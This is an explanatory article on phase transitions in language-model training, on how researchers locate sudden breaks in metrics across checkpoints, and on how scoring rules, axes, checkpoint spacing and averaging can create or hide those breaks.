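# Phase transitions in language-model training: locating sudden breaks and reading what they say about skills

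## What a phase transition in training is

A phase transition in the training of a language model is a large change in some measurement of the model within a short stretch of training, usually after a long stretch in which the measurement hardly changed. The measurement can be a score on a grammar test or something inside the network, such as which words one of its components draws on. Researchers also call such an event a break or a breakthrough. They study these events partly because knowing when a model acquired a skill makes it easier to trace the skill to a mechanism. Phase transitions also matter for testing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if a capability can appear after a little more training, testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one.

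### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit real text. Most current models train on next-token prediction, including Pythia, a family of open models often used in this research. In an example from Trott's *How a model got its weights*, a good model given "I like my coffee with cream and" assigns a high probability to "sugar". BERT, an older model from Google, instead trains by predicting masked tokens, commonly 15 percent of the total, from the words on both sides.

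The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A loss curve plots the average loss over many tokens.

In one training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The amount of text per step varies between training runs. A thousand steps cover about two billion tokens in Pythia, but only about 131 million in the BERT runs that Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, where each step takes 256 sequences of 512 tokens.

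A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Researchers date a change by measuring successive checkpoints, so the date can be no more precise than the gap between them. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and, often, the order of its data. Runs with different seeds produce different networks, so a date from a single run may not hold for other runs. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe models as snapshots of an unfolding process, and they point out that averaging over seeds is a choice to treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise.

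### One prompt, from words to a verb

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys", but a model that goes by the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", will predict "is".

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. Apart from attention, the operations in a layer process each position separately. For each token, an attention head computes weights over the tokens it can use (earlier ones in Pythia, those on both sides in BERT) and adds a weighted mix of information from them to that token's vector. Pythia predicts the verb from the position of "cabinet", so it needs the information that "keys" is plural at that position, and only attention can move it there.

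The vector at "cabinet" after the last layer is the hidden state, *h*. The readout, also called the unembedding matrix, holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by a token's row gives that token's score, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities. Whether the model favours "are" over "is" therefore depends on the sign of one number, the margin:

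*m* = *h* · (*w*<sub>are</sub> − *w*<sub>is</sub>)

If *m* is positive, "are" scores higher. Training changes both factors, the hidden state and the readout rows, and the output alone does not show which of them changed.

In an invented example, the hidden state has two entries. The first is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second is always 3. Early in training, the difference between the two rows is (0, −0.5), so the margin is −1.5 for every prompt and the model always picks "is". On a test with equally many singular and plural subjects, it scores 50 percent, which is chance. Later the difference becomes (2, −0.5), while the hidden states stay the same. The margin is now 0.5 for plural subjects and −3.5 for singular ones, so the model gets every prompt right.

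A linear probe would have found the information at the earlier point. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states, here with the labels "singular" and "plural". The probe learns its own direction in the hidden state and bypasses the readout. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is there in an easily separable form, but not that the model uses it.

### Why a smooth loss can hide sudden changes

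A loss curve usually looks smooth even when a model acquires skills abruptly, largely because the loss is averaged over all tokens and a skill may affect only a few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss falls by 0.0002 nats, which is too small to see on a plot, however sudden the change was.

Averaging also hides sudden drops when they happen at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, illustrate this with S-shaped curves whose steep drops come at different moments. The average of these curves is a gentle slope, and adding more curves makes each drop harder to see. The quantisation model of scaling, which Barez and colleagues cite, gives a reason to expect this spread in timing. On this account, models learn discrete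 units of skill, which occur in the data at very different frequencies.

Improvements on some tokens can also cancel out declines on others in the total loss. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed single tokens from the opening of the first Harry Potter book through an abrupt change early in training. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" each time before. This change was unusual because it was widespread enough to leave a visible bump on the total loss.

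A smooth curve may have no hidden breaks, so a hidden break has to be demonstrated in each case. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a case where the finer measurements are smooth too. During language pretraining, the periodic structure in a model's representations of numbers grew steadily from the start for periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so did the accuracy of linear probes for it.

### Where the words come from

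The vocabulary largely settled in 2022. In March, Olsson and colleagues called the abrupt window they observed a "phase change" and offered melting ice as a possible analogy. In June, Wei, Tay and colleagues popularised "emergence" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They adapted a definition that goes back to Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", in which quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behaviour, and they took "phase transition" from a 1987 paper by Huberman and Hogg. "Breakthrough" came from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative test suite, although *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Ganguli and colleagues for it. "Break" comes from work on fitting scaling curves. In 2023, Chen and colleagues said they were using all four terms interchangeably.

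The term "phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics than in descriptions of training. In physics, it describes a system at equilibrium. An experimenter varies a control parameter such as temperature, lets the system settle at each value, and finds a critical value at which some property of the settled state changes singularly. Strictly, the singularity exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. A network in training is finite and does not settle between steps. Its break may occur at a different step when the seed changes, and its curve may look vertical only because the checkpoints are widely spaced.

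Stricter versions do exist. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, observe that the formal status of sudden drops during training has remained elusive, and they set beside them a kind of transition that mathematics does define. Bayesian learning keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, given *n* training examples. Each region α of the space of weights then has a cost, roughly

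*F*<sub>α</sub>(*n*) ≈ *n* *L*<sub>α</sub> + λ<sub>α</sub> log *n* + *c*<sub>α</sub>

Here *L*<sub>α</sub> is the loss at the best point of the region, *c*<sub>α</sub> is roughly constant, and λ<sub>α</sub> is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity at that point. The distribution concentrates on the region where the sum of these terms is smallest. With few examples, that can be a simple region with a high loss. As *n* grows, the loss term outweighs the logarithmic term, and at some critical *n* the distribution jumps to a region with lower loss and higher complexity.

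The network in that study passes six features through two hidden dimensions. When its weights change from a pentagon to a hexagon, the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048 and the coefficient rises from 7 to 8.5. In ordinary training of the same network, each drop in loss also came with a jump in estimated complexity. From this the researchers conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each sudden drop. But *n* counts examples rather than training steps, and a six-feature network is far simpler than a language model.

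Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, stay closer to the physics and work with real language models. They describe a document at each layer by two numbers. The first is how far its tokens are from those of other documents, relative to their own spread, and the second is how many directions that spread uses. Plotting these numbers layer by layer gives a path. The paths of eight trained models all end in one small central region, while most paths from 156 untrained networks drift away from it. With the training step as control parameter, Song and colleagues interpret the training of Pythia-1.4B as a transition between the two phases. This is recognisably a phase diagram, but its boundary is empirical, and the two clouds of points overlap around it. It also describes the geometry of whole documents, so it can't be used to date when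 a model starts getting verbs right.

The word "emergence" has a similar problem. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) objects that the word has a stricter meaning in complexity science than a sudden or surprising gain. It argues that emergent intelligence involves solving a broad range of problems with a few coarse-grained descriptions, and that a jump in a test score is not evidence of this. Researchers who study training use these terms in a much weaker sense. Barez and colleagues apply "phase transition" to qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations "without assuming that they change simultaneously or discontinuously".

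### Change over time and change over size

The shared vocabulary also hides a difference in what is on the horizontal axis. In the plots of Wei and colleagues every point is a separate model, and the axis is the total compute that went into training it. On a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until one with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. In another family, Google's LaMDA, the jump came at 68 billion. Larger models in these families also trained with more compute, so the plots cannot separate the effect of size from that of longer training. (All-or-nothing scoring can manufacture some of these jumps, a problem that curves over time share.)

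A break over training time occurs within a single run, in which each checkpoint develops from the one before. It can occur without a jump across model sizes, and vice versa. For example, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, that is, how much it gains from additional context. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as a type of attention head called the induction head formed. The gain then stayed about constant, and it was about the same in small models as in large ones. A plot of the gain in finished models against their size would therefore be nearly flat and wouldn't show the rise during training. Conversely, a 13-billion-parameter model that can add where a smaller one cannot may still have learned addition gradually.

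### Two onsets for one skill

A break point is the training step at which the change starts, according to a stated rule. The same skill can have several break points, because each measurement has its own curve. A break point is an internal onset if the measurement is taken inside the model, and a behavioural onset if it is taken on the model's outputs.

For "The keys to the cabinet", the internal onset is the step at which probe accuracy rises sharply, as the probe begins to decode from the hidden state that the subject is plural. The behavioural onset is the step at which the model starts to choose "are". A single prompt isn't enough to measure either onset, since a model that always picks "are" would pass it. The simplest test set in *Learning to Read Out* has 320 prompts of this kind, balanced between singular and plural subjects. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to its ceiling by step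 512, roughly a billion tokens into training, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A smaller model, Pythia-1B, still favoured "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000.

Chen and colleagues found the same order in BERT using a different internal measurement, attention between grammatically related words. They called the two points in training the structure onset and the capabilities onset. This order does not always hold. In Pythia-14m, the smallest of the family, Trott saw attention from "lamb" to words like "marinated" rise at the same time as the model's ability to tell the meat from the animal. An internal mechanism may also grow so gradually that it has no clear onset, even when the behaviour it supports appears abruptly.

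Studying a skill across a set of checkpoints therefore involves finding where in training the break occurs and checking whether it is real or a product of the scoring rule, the checkpoint spacing or one lucky seed. It also involves determining whether the internal or the behavioural onset comes first.

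## Choosing the measurement and the checkpoints

A researcher has to choose which curve to plot before looking for a break in it. The score on the vertical axis, the measure of training progress on the horizontal axis and the spacing of the checkpoints can each make a gradual change look sudden or a sudden one look gradual.

### Four scores for one answer

The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" again serves as the example, with "are" as the correct next word. Accuracy, the simplest score, is 1 if the model picks "are" and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over many prompts. Log-probability is the loss on "are" with the sign reversed. Rank is the position of "are" when all the tokens in the vocabulary are sorted by score. The margin compares "are" with a single alternative, "is".

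Accuracy tends to change later than other measures of the same skill. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested small GPT-2 models on random sequences that occur twice in a row, so that a model can predict the second copy from the first. A model that raises the correct token from last place to second in a vocabulary of 50,257 has learned a great deal, but its accuracy is still zero because the correct token isn't ranked first. In one model with 125 million parameters, accuracy and the correct token's mean rank both changed abruptly, but accuracy changed slightly later.

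A steadily growing margin can by itself produce a jump in accuracy. In the invented network used earlier, the hidden state is (1, 3) for a plural subject and (−1, 3) for a singular one. Let the difference between the two readout rows be (*a*, −0.5), and let *a* grow steadily from 0 to 2 during training. The margin in favour of the correct verb is then *a* − 1.5 for plural subjects and *a* + 1.5 for singular ones. Accuracy stays at 50 percent until *a* passes 1.5, then jumps to 100 percent. The average margin equals *a* throughout, so its curve is a straight line. Real prompts have different margins, which cross zero at different steps, so the accuracy curve is less steep.

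### The argument that metrics create the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used this kind of arithmetic to make a general objection to claims of emergence. On BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent of the abilities that earlier annotators had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, and exact string match gives 1 only if the entire output matches the target.

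For exact match, the argument starts from the loss. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly. An answer of *L* tokens counts as correct only if every token is correct, and if errors at different tokens are independent, that happens with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. (Independence does not actually hold, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.)

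Their argument is about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training steps. In the invented run below, *p* rises by 0.2 every thousand steps and the answer has five tokens.

| Step | *p* | Accuracy, *p*<sup>5</sup> | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*) | Log-probability of the answer, 5 ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 | −8.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 1.0% | 3 | −4.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.6 | 7.8% | 2 | −2.6 |
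| 4,000 | 0.8 | 32.8% | 1 | −1.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the gain in accuracy comes in the last thousand steps, even though the number of wrong tokens falls by one in each interval. A small test makes the curve look even sharper. At step 1,000 the model gets one answer in 3,125 right, so it will almost always score zero on a test with 100 questions, and the early part of the curve will look flat.

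Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which roughly counts the wrong tokens, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept accuracy as the metric but generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. For LaMDA, the jumps also disappeared when they replaced multiple choice grade with the Brier score, the squared error between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

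Some critics object to the replacement metric, token edit distance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and only weakly tracked exact match. These are good reasons not to use edit distance to measure skill. But if a smoothly rising *p* already accounts for the accuracy curve, there is still no sudden event to explain.

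A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had looked at metrics that give credit to outputs that partly match the target. On three BIG-Bench tasks, the jumps remained under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, so exact match doesn't fully explain them. But partial credit doesn't make a score linear, and Schaeffer and colleagues list a version of ROUGE among the metrics that can distort a smooth trend.

### Breaks that survive a smoother score

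The evidence so far comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. A break within a single run needs its own check, which Chen and colleagues carried out for BERT. They had first measured attention by counting how often a head's strongest attention fell on the grammatically related word, and they replaced that count with the amount of attention on the word. Their grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable. They replaced its right-or-wrong score with *p*/(*p* + *p̄*), where *p* is the model's probability for the acceptable sentence and *p̄* its probability for the other. Both breaks remained clear with the new measurements.

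The attention result is more convincing because *p*/(*p* + *p̄*) can make a steady trend look sharper near *p* = *p̄*. The ratio is continuous, but it is an S-shaped function of log *p* − log *p̄* and is steepest where the two probabilities are equal.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found that a turning point remained when they used continuous metrics. They tested checkpoints of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on two sets of four-option exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all became better than chance once the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. Performance then improved gradually, so the result is evidence for a threshold rather than a jump.

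The Brier score had been improving before the threshold, but it had not beaten 0.75, the score for assigning 25 percent to each of the four options. Presumably the models had learned to put less probability on arbitrary answers but had not yet learned any of the right ones. A continuous score can therefore improve without any gain in the skill it is meant to measure.

Single-token answers avoid the *p*<sup>*L*</sup> problem. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave Pythia models a string followed by the same string without its last token. The probability of the missing token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. All-or-nothing scoring can't easily explain this jump, but a steady rise in log-probability could also look sudden when plotted as probability.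 If the log-probability rises by one nat per checkpoint, the probability grows 2.7-fold each time, so its plot looks flat and then surges. Plotting the log-probability would show whether the improvement was sudden or steady.

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that a jump in an all-or-nothing score isn't, by itself, evidence of a jump in the model. Their result doesn't rule out sudden changes in models, and the attention measurements in BERT are a good example of one. It's also unclear whether the smoother score dates a change more accurately.

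Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, recorded log-probability and accuracy for small transformers learning tasks such as sorting and multiplication. Log-probability crossed the midpoint between its first and last values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50 percent. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 percent. Because the models could not yet do the task, Billa dates acquisition by accuracy.

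The table above shows why the gap is so large. The log-probability of the answer rises from −8.0 to 0 and passes the midpoint, −4.0, near step 2,240, when *p* is 0.45 and accuracy is about 2 percent. Accuracy passes 50 percent only near step 4,350. Log-probability rises most while the correct answer goes from very unlikely to somewhat unlikely, and accuracy barely changes during that period.

Changing the threshold for counting a skill as acquired can reverse the apparent order of two events. Billa compared when a model acquired each skill with when its hidden states collapsed into fewer directions. On hard tasks in the 85-million-parameter model, the collapse came first in only 22 percent of cases when acquisition was dated to the midpoint of the rise in log-probability. It came first in every case when acquisition required 90 percent of the rise, where accuracy was typically 50 to 90 percent.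 It is probably sensible to plot both scores, using log-probability to judge whether the change was sudden and accuracy to judge when the model could do the task.

### Steps, tokens and other clocks

The horizontal axis usually counts training steps. Counting tokens instead changes only the units within a run that uses the same amount of text at every step, but it can change the conclusion when comparing runs. Aoyama and colleagues trained the same small model with different batch sizes and recorded when induction heads formed. The heads formed after roughly 3,200 steps with 16 sequences per batch, and after roughly 800 steps with 512. The larger batch took fewer steps but more tokens, about 430 million compared with about 53 million for the smaller batch.

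Updates also differ in how far they move the weights. If updates became larger for a while, ordinary progress would take fewer of them and might look like a break. Chen and colleagues considered this for BERT. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, rises during warm-up and then declines steadily, and the breaks came well after warm-up ended at step 10,000. They also replotted their curves against the overall size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting values, and the length of the path travelled since the start, and the breaks appeared in all three plots. They estimated the path length by adding up straight lines between checkpoints, so the real path is at least as long.

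Du and colleagues used the pretraining loss as the horizontal axis, which makes models of different sizes comparable. At equal loss, their models had nearly equal scores on all 12 tasks, regardless of size or number of training tokens. However, loss values depend on the tokeniser and the training text, so a threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to models trained on other data. The axis also doesn't suit the BERT case, where the loss and the internal measurement change abruptly together, because two simultaneous jumps can look like a gentle slope when plotted against each other.

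Logarithmic axes are common because much of what happens in training happens early, but they make early changes look more gradual and late ones more abrupt than a linear axis does. A Pythia run ends at step 143,000. On a linear axis covering the whole run, a change between steps 500 and 1,000 takes up 0.35 percent of the width and looks vertical, while a change between steps 50,000 and 100,000 takes up 35 percent. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, every doubling has the same width, so both changes take up 5.8 percent.

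It can even make a break out of a straight line. Suppose a score rises by the same amount at every step and reaches 100 at step 143,000. At step 1,000, already 58 percent of the way along the logarithmic axis, the score is 0.7. Nine tenths of the rise falls in the last fifth of the plot, which looks like a long plateau and then a takeoff. (The sharp curves that Schaeffer and colleagues derive also assume a logarithmic axis, in their case for model size.)

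In general, for a score *y* at step *t*,

d*y*/d(ln *t*) = *t* · d*y*/d*t*

A curve's slope on a logarithmic step axis is its ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, which gives later steps more weight. If the break is defined as the steepest point of the curve, switching to a logarithmic axis can move it to a later step with the same data.

### How far apart the checkpoints are

Most researchers who date breaks in large models have to use whatever checkpoints the developers saved. Pythia is popular for this because its checkpoints were saved unusually often early in training. Baherwani and colleagues describe a checkpoint at initialisation, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000, which makes 154 in all.

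Pythia's schedule has too few checkpoints just after the dense part. Pythia trains on about two billion tokens per thousand steps, so the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would correspond to steps 1,200 to 2,400. The only checkpoint in that range is at step 2,000.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found the public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 too sparse for studying how induction patterns develop. They trained their own copy of the 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They used the same text in a different order and different hardware, so changes may occur at different steps than in the public model.

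Other public families are less suitable for studying early breaks. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the OLMo models released in 2024 have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the first after about 4 billion tokens. Earlier studies found that induction heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training, so in OLMo they have probably formed before the first usable checkpoint.

MultiBERTs is a public set of 25 BERT runs, but only five have intermediate checkpoints. When Chen and colleagues looked for their syntax breaks in those five, they could see that the internal measurement had risen and levelled off within the first 20,000 steps, but not when the rise began. The public runs are compatible with the result from the team's own models but can't confirm its timing.

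Researchers who train their own models can put checkpoints where they expect the change. Billa saved every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. Aoyama and colleagues used only 30 checkpoints for a run of a billion tokens, but placed the first at 250,000 tokens and widened the gaps as training went on. Both schedules suit skills that appear early. If a skill appears late, its date is less precise, though the error may still be small relative to the length of training.

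Baherwani and colleagues date a change to the midpoint between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that succeeds. For most of a Pythia run, this estimate can be off by up to 500 steps. They find the two checkpoints by binary search, repeatedly testing one in the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the change. This takes about eight evaluations instead of 154. The search works only if a model never loses the skill once it has acquired it, which they confirmed for their tasks. On a noisy curve that crosses the threshold several times, the search could land on any of the crossings.

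Wide gaps between checkpoints obscure how abrupt a change was, as well as when it happened. A rise that takes 800 steps and a rise that takes one step look the same if both fall between the same two checkpoints. The jumps in Pythia's correct-token probability are sudden relative to a run of 143,000 steps, but they may be spread over hundreds of updates. If an internal change and a behavioural change both begin in the same gap, the data can't show which began first.

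### What averaging does to a break

Averaging over seeds reduces noise, but it can smooth out breaks, just as averaging over tokens does in the loss. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 in each of ten runs with different seeds, at step 10,000 in the first run, step 20,000 in the second, and so on up to 100,000. The average then rises in ten equal increases of 0.1. After the fifth jump it is 0.5, although every run scores either 0 or 1.

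How much this matters depends on how much the dates vary between seeds. In Billa's experiments, changing the seed typically moved the acquisition of a hard task by 300 to 3,600 steps, far more than the 100-step gap between early checkpoints. Induction heads form at more consistent times. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the date was between about 2 and 16 percent, so averaging over seeds would blur that break only a little. Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds for each size of Pythia model and found a much wider spread on the repeated-string task, with some of the smaller models never acquiring the skill.

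Examples of the same task can also break at different times within one run. Baherwani and colleagues found this in the repeated-string task, even though the examples relied on partly the same components. In the 410-million-parameter model, the 16 attention heads that mattered most for one example overlapped with those for another by 23 percent on average, against 5 percent expected by chance. They therefore ran their main analysis on single prompts. This keeps the jump sharp, but a date from one prompt may reflect a quirk of that prompt, so it needs repeating on others. (Splitting the loss by example extends the same idea to skills that nobody has named in advance.)

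Averages over tasks have the same weakness. The overall BLiMP score combines 67 sets of sentence pairs, so an abrupt gain on a few of them would barely change it. Chen and colleagues broke down the average for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and found that most but not all tasks improved abruptly at the structure onset.

Smoothing a single curve over time can be similarly misleading. Du and colleagues took the curves of Meta's LLaMA models from published plots and found that, early in training, the 65-billion-parameter model unexpectedly did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect this is because the plots used exponential smoothing, a running average that distorts the first points most, but they could not check without the original checkpoints.

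The simplest remedy is to find when the break occurs for each run and each example separately, then average those times rather than the curves. The spread of the times is itself a result, and seeds that never acquire the skill stay visible. In an averaged curve, those seeds would only lower the final plateau, and a reader could easily conclude that every model had half learned the skill.

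## Formulas and thresholds that mark the break

Dating the break in each run requires a rule for choosing a single training step from the curve. Some rules use the point where the curve bends upwards, and others use the first checkpoint that reaches a set level. The resulting steps often differ by more than the gap between checkpoints.

The invented curve below is for comparing the rules. It shows a model's accuracy on a grammar test with two choices per question, so guessing scores 0.50.

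| Step | 0 | 5K | 10K | 15K | 20K | 25K | 30K | 35K | 40K | 45K | 50K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .50 | .51 | .52 | .54 | .56 | .68 | .76 | .79 | .80 | .80 | .80 |

Two thirds of the rise comes between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Reasonable rules can date the break anywhere from step 15,000 to step 35,000.

### The sharpest upward bend

For their BERT runs, Chen and colleagues look for the step at which the curve turns upwards most sharply:

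break(*f*, *D*) = the *t* that maximises [*f*(*t* + *D*) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − *D*)]

Here *f*(*t*) is the measurement at step *t*, and *D* is a number of steps that the researcher chooses (5,000 in the example). The first bracket is the gain over the next *D* steps, and the second is the gain over the previous *D* steps. The whole expression is a second difference. Dividing it by *D*² approximates the curve's acceleration and doesn't change where the maximum falls.

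At step 20,000 with *D* = 5,000, the invented model is about to gain 0.12 and has just gained 0.02, so the second difference is 0.10. The other values are:

| *t* | *D* = 5K | *D* = 10K | *D* = 15K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5K | 0.00 | – | – |
| 10K | 0.01 | 0.02 | – |
| 15K | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 20K | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 25K | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 30K | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| 35K | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
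| 40K | −0.01 | −0.04 | – |
| 45K | 0.00 | – | – |

With *D* at 5,000 or 10,000, the break is at step 20,000. With *D* at 15,000, steps 15,000 and 20,000 tie.

The rule marks the start of a rise. The invented curve is steepest later, between steps 20,000 and 25,000. On a logistic S-curve with a small *D*, acceleration peaks when the score has completed 21 percent of its rise. The invented curve has completed 20 percent of its rise at step 20,000, so it behaves much like a logistic curve.

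Chen and colleagues measured the size of the attention break in BERT as the gain over the 5,000 steps after its onset. On the invented curve, this gain is 0.12.

### Noise, distance and sign

The formula returns a step for any curve, including one with no break. Suppose a model never learns the task and scores .50, .51, .49, .50, .52, .50, .49, .52, .50, .50 and .51 at the same eleven checkpoints. With *D* = 5,000, the formula puts a break at step 30,000, where the second difference is 0.04 only because a low score came between two higher ones.

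The researcher therefore has to decide separately whether a break occurred at all. Chen and colleagues, for example, marked neither onset in runs where they penalised attention between grammatically related words, because neither was clear.

Noise affects the second difference more than a single score, because the formula combines three scores and counts the middle one twice. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of the second difference is √(1 + 4 + 1) σ, or about 2.4σ. On a test with 320 questions, σ is about 0.028 near chance, so the second difference has an error of about 0.07. The invented break of 0.10 is only one and a half times that. Large benchmarks mostly avoid this problem. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, so σ for the overall score would be about 0.002 if the pairs were independent.

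A larger *D* also makes a break easier to distinguish from noise. In the table, the maximum grows from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.18 as *D* increases, while the error from noise stays the same. But a larger *D* also dates the break less precisely, especially when the break is abrupt. Suppose accuracy is 0.50 up to step 20,000 and 0.80 from step 25,000 on. With *D* = 15,000, the second difference is 0.30 at both step 15,000 and step 20,000, because the first two scores come before the jump and the third comes after it. All steps up to a distance *D* before a clean jump tie for the maximum in this way, and most software returns the earliest.

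The choice of *D* also limits which steps the formula can return, because it needs scores from *D* steps before and *D* steps after. On the invented curve with *D* = 25,000, only step 25,000 qualifies, so the formula returns it even though the second difference there is −0.06 and the curve is bending downwards. With *D* = 5,000, the formula can't return any step before 5,000, so it would miss much of what happens early in a Pythia run unless the researcher chose a much smaller *D*.

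If no checkpoint exists at the required distance, Chen and colleagues infer the value from the checkpoints that do exist, which can move the measured break. Suppose the invented curve had checkpoints only at steps 5,000, 15,000, 25,000, 35,000 and 45,000, and a researcher filled the gaps with straight lines. The inferred accuracy at step 20,000 would be 0.61 instead of 0.56, and the break would move to step 15,000. Straight lines have no bends, so when *D* is no larger than the gaps between checkpoints, the sharpest bend has to fall on a saved checkpoint.

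The formula also suits only measurements that rise, such as accuracy. On a falling loss, the largest second difference is where a steep fall slows down. For example, subtracting the invented accuracy from 1 turns it into an error rate. With *D* = 5,000, the formula then gives step 30,000, where the fall slows from 0.08 to 0.03 per interval. To get step 20,000 back, the researcher has to reverse the sign of the curve or look for the minimum second difference instead of the maximum.

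Chen and colleagues also report a break in the loss itself, at around step 6,000 when they suppressed syntactic attention. If that step is meant to mark where the loss starts to fall faster, the formula needs the reversed sign. A typical loss curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, and the unreversed formula would pick out the flattening.

### Fixed levels

The simplest threshold rule picks the first checkpoint at which the score reaches a fixed level. On the invented curve, a level of 0.60 gives step 25,000, and a level of 0.70 gives step 30,000. A level of 0.90 gives no step, because the model never scores that high. That is the right result for a model that never learns the task, but the second-difference rule always gives a step.

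The step at which a model reaches a fixed score marks when it became competent, provided the score is a sensible pass mark for the test. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses a threshold of 99 percent accuracy on test examples to study grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early and only much later gets new examples right. In nine runs with the same training settings, the networks reached that threshold at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps. The threshold is sensible here because such networks often become nearly perfect at their one task. It would be too high for BLiMP, on which Chen and colleagues' ordinary BERT models averaged 74 percent after 100,000 steps.

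The threshold also has to be clearly above chance. Billa dates acquisition to the first step at which accuracy is at least 0.5 and stays there for three consecutive checkpoints. That is a demanding test for three-digit addition, where guessing almost never gives the right sum, but not for parity, where the answer is always ODD or EVEN and guessing already scores about 0.5. On six-bit parity, accuracy at the last checkpoint before acquisition was between 0.42 and 0.49 in all five model sizes that Billa reports, so some of those dates may mark a small fluctuation around chance instead of a skill.

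This probably has little effect on Billa's main conclusion, that hidden states collapse into fewer directions before a model learns a hard task. The hard tasks are addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, where 0.5 is mostly far above chance. Billa also tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, and required the score to hold for 3, 5 or 10 checkpoints. The collapse came first on every hard task under all of these settings.

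### Shares of the best score

A researcher who doesn't know what score to expect can set the threshold as a share of the best score the model reaches. On the invented curve, 90 percent of the best score is 0.72, which puts the break at step 30,000.

A threshold set as a share of the best score has to take chance into account. Half of the best score is 0.40, which is worse than guessing, so the invented model passes that threshold at step 0. Using a share of the rise from chance to the best score avoids this. Ninety percent of the way from 0.50 to 0.80 is 0.77, which the model reaches at step 35,000.

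A harder problem is that the best score depends on how long training lasts. If the invented run continued and reached 0.90, the 90 percent level would become 0.81. The date would then move past step 50,000, even though the first 50,000 steps were unchanged.

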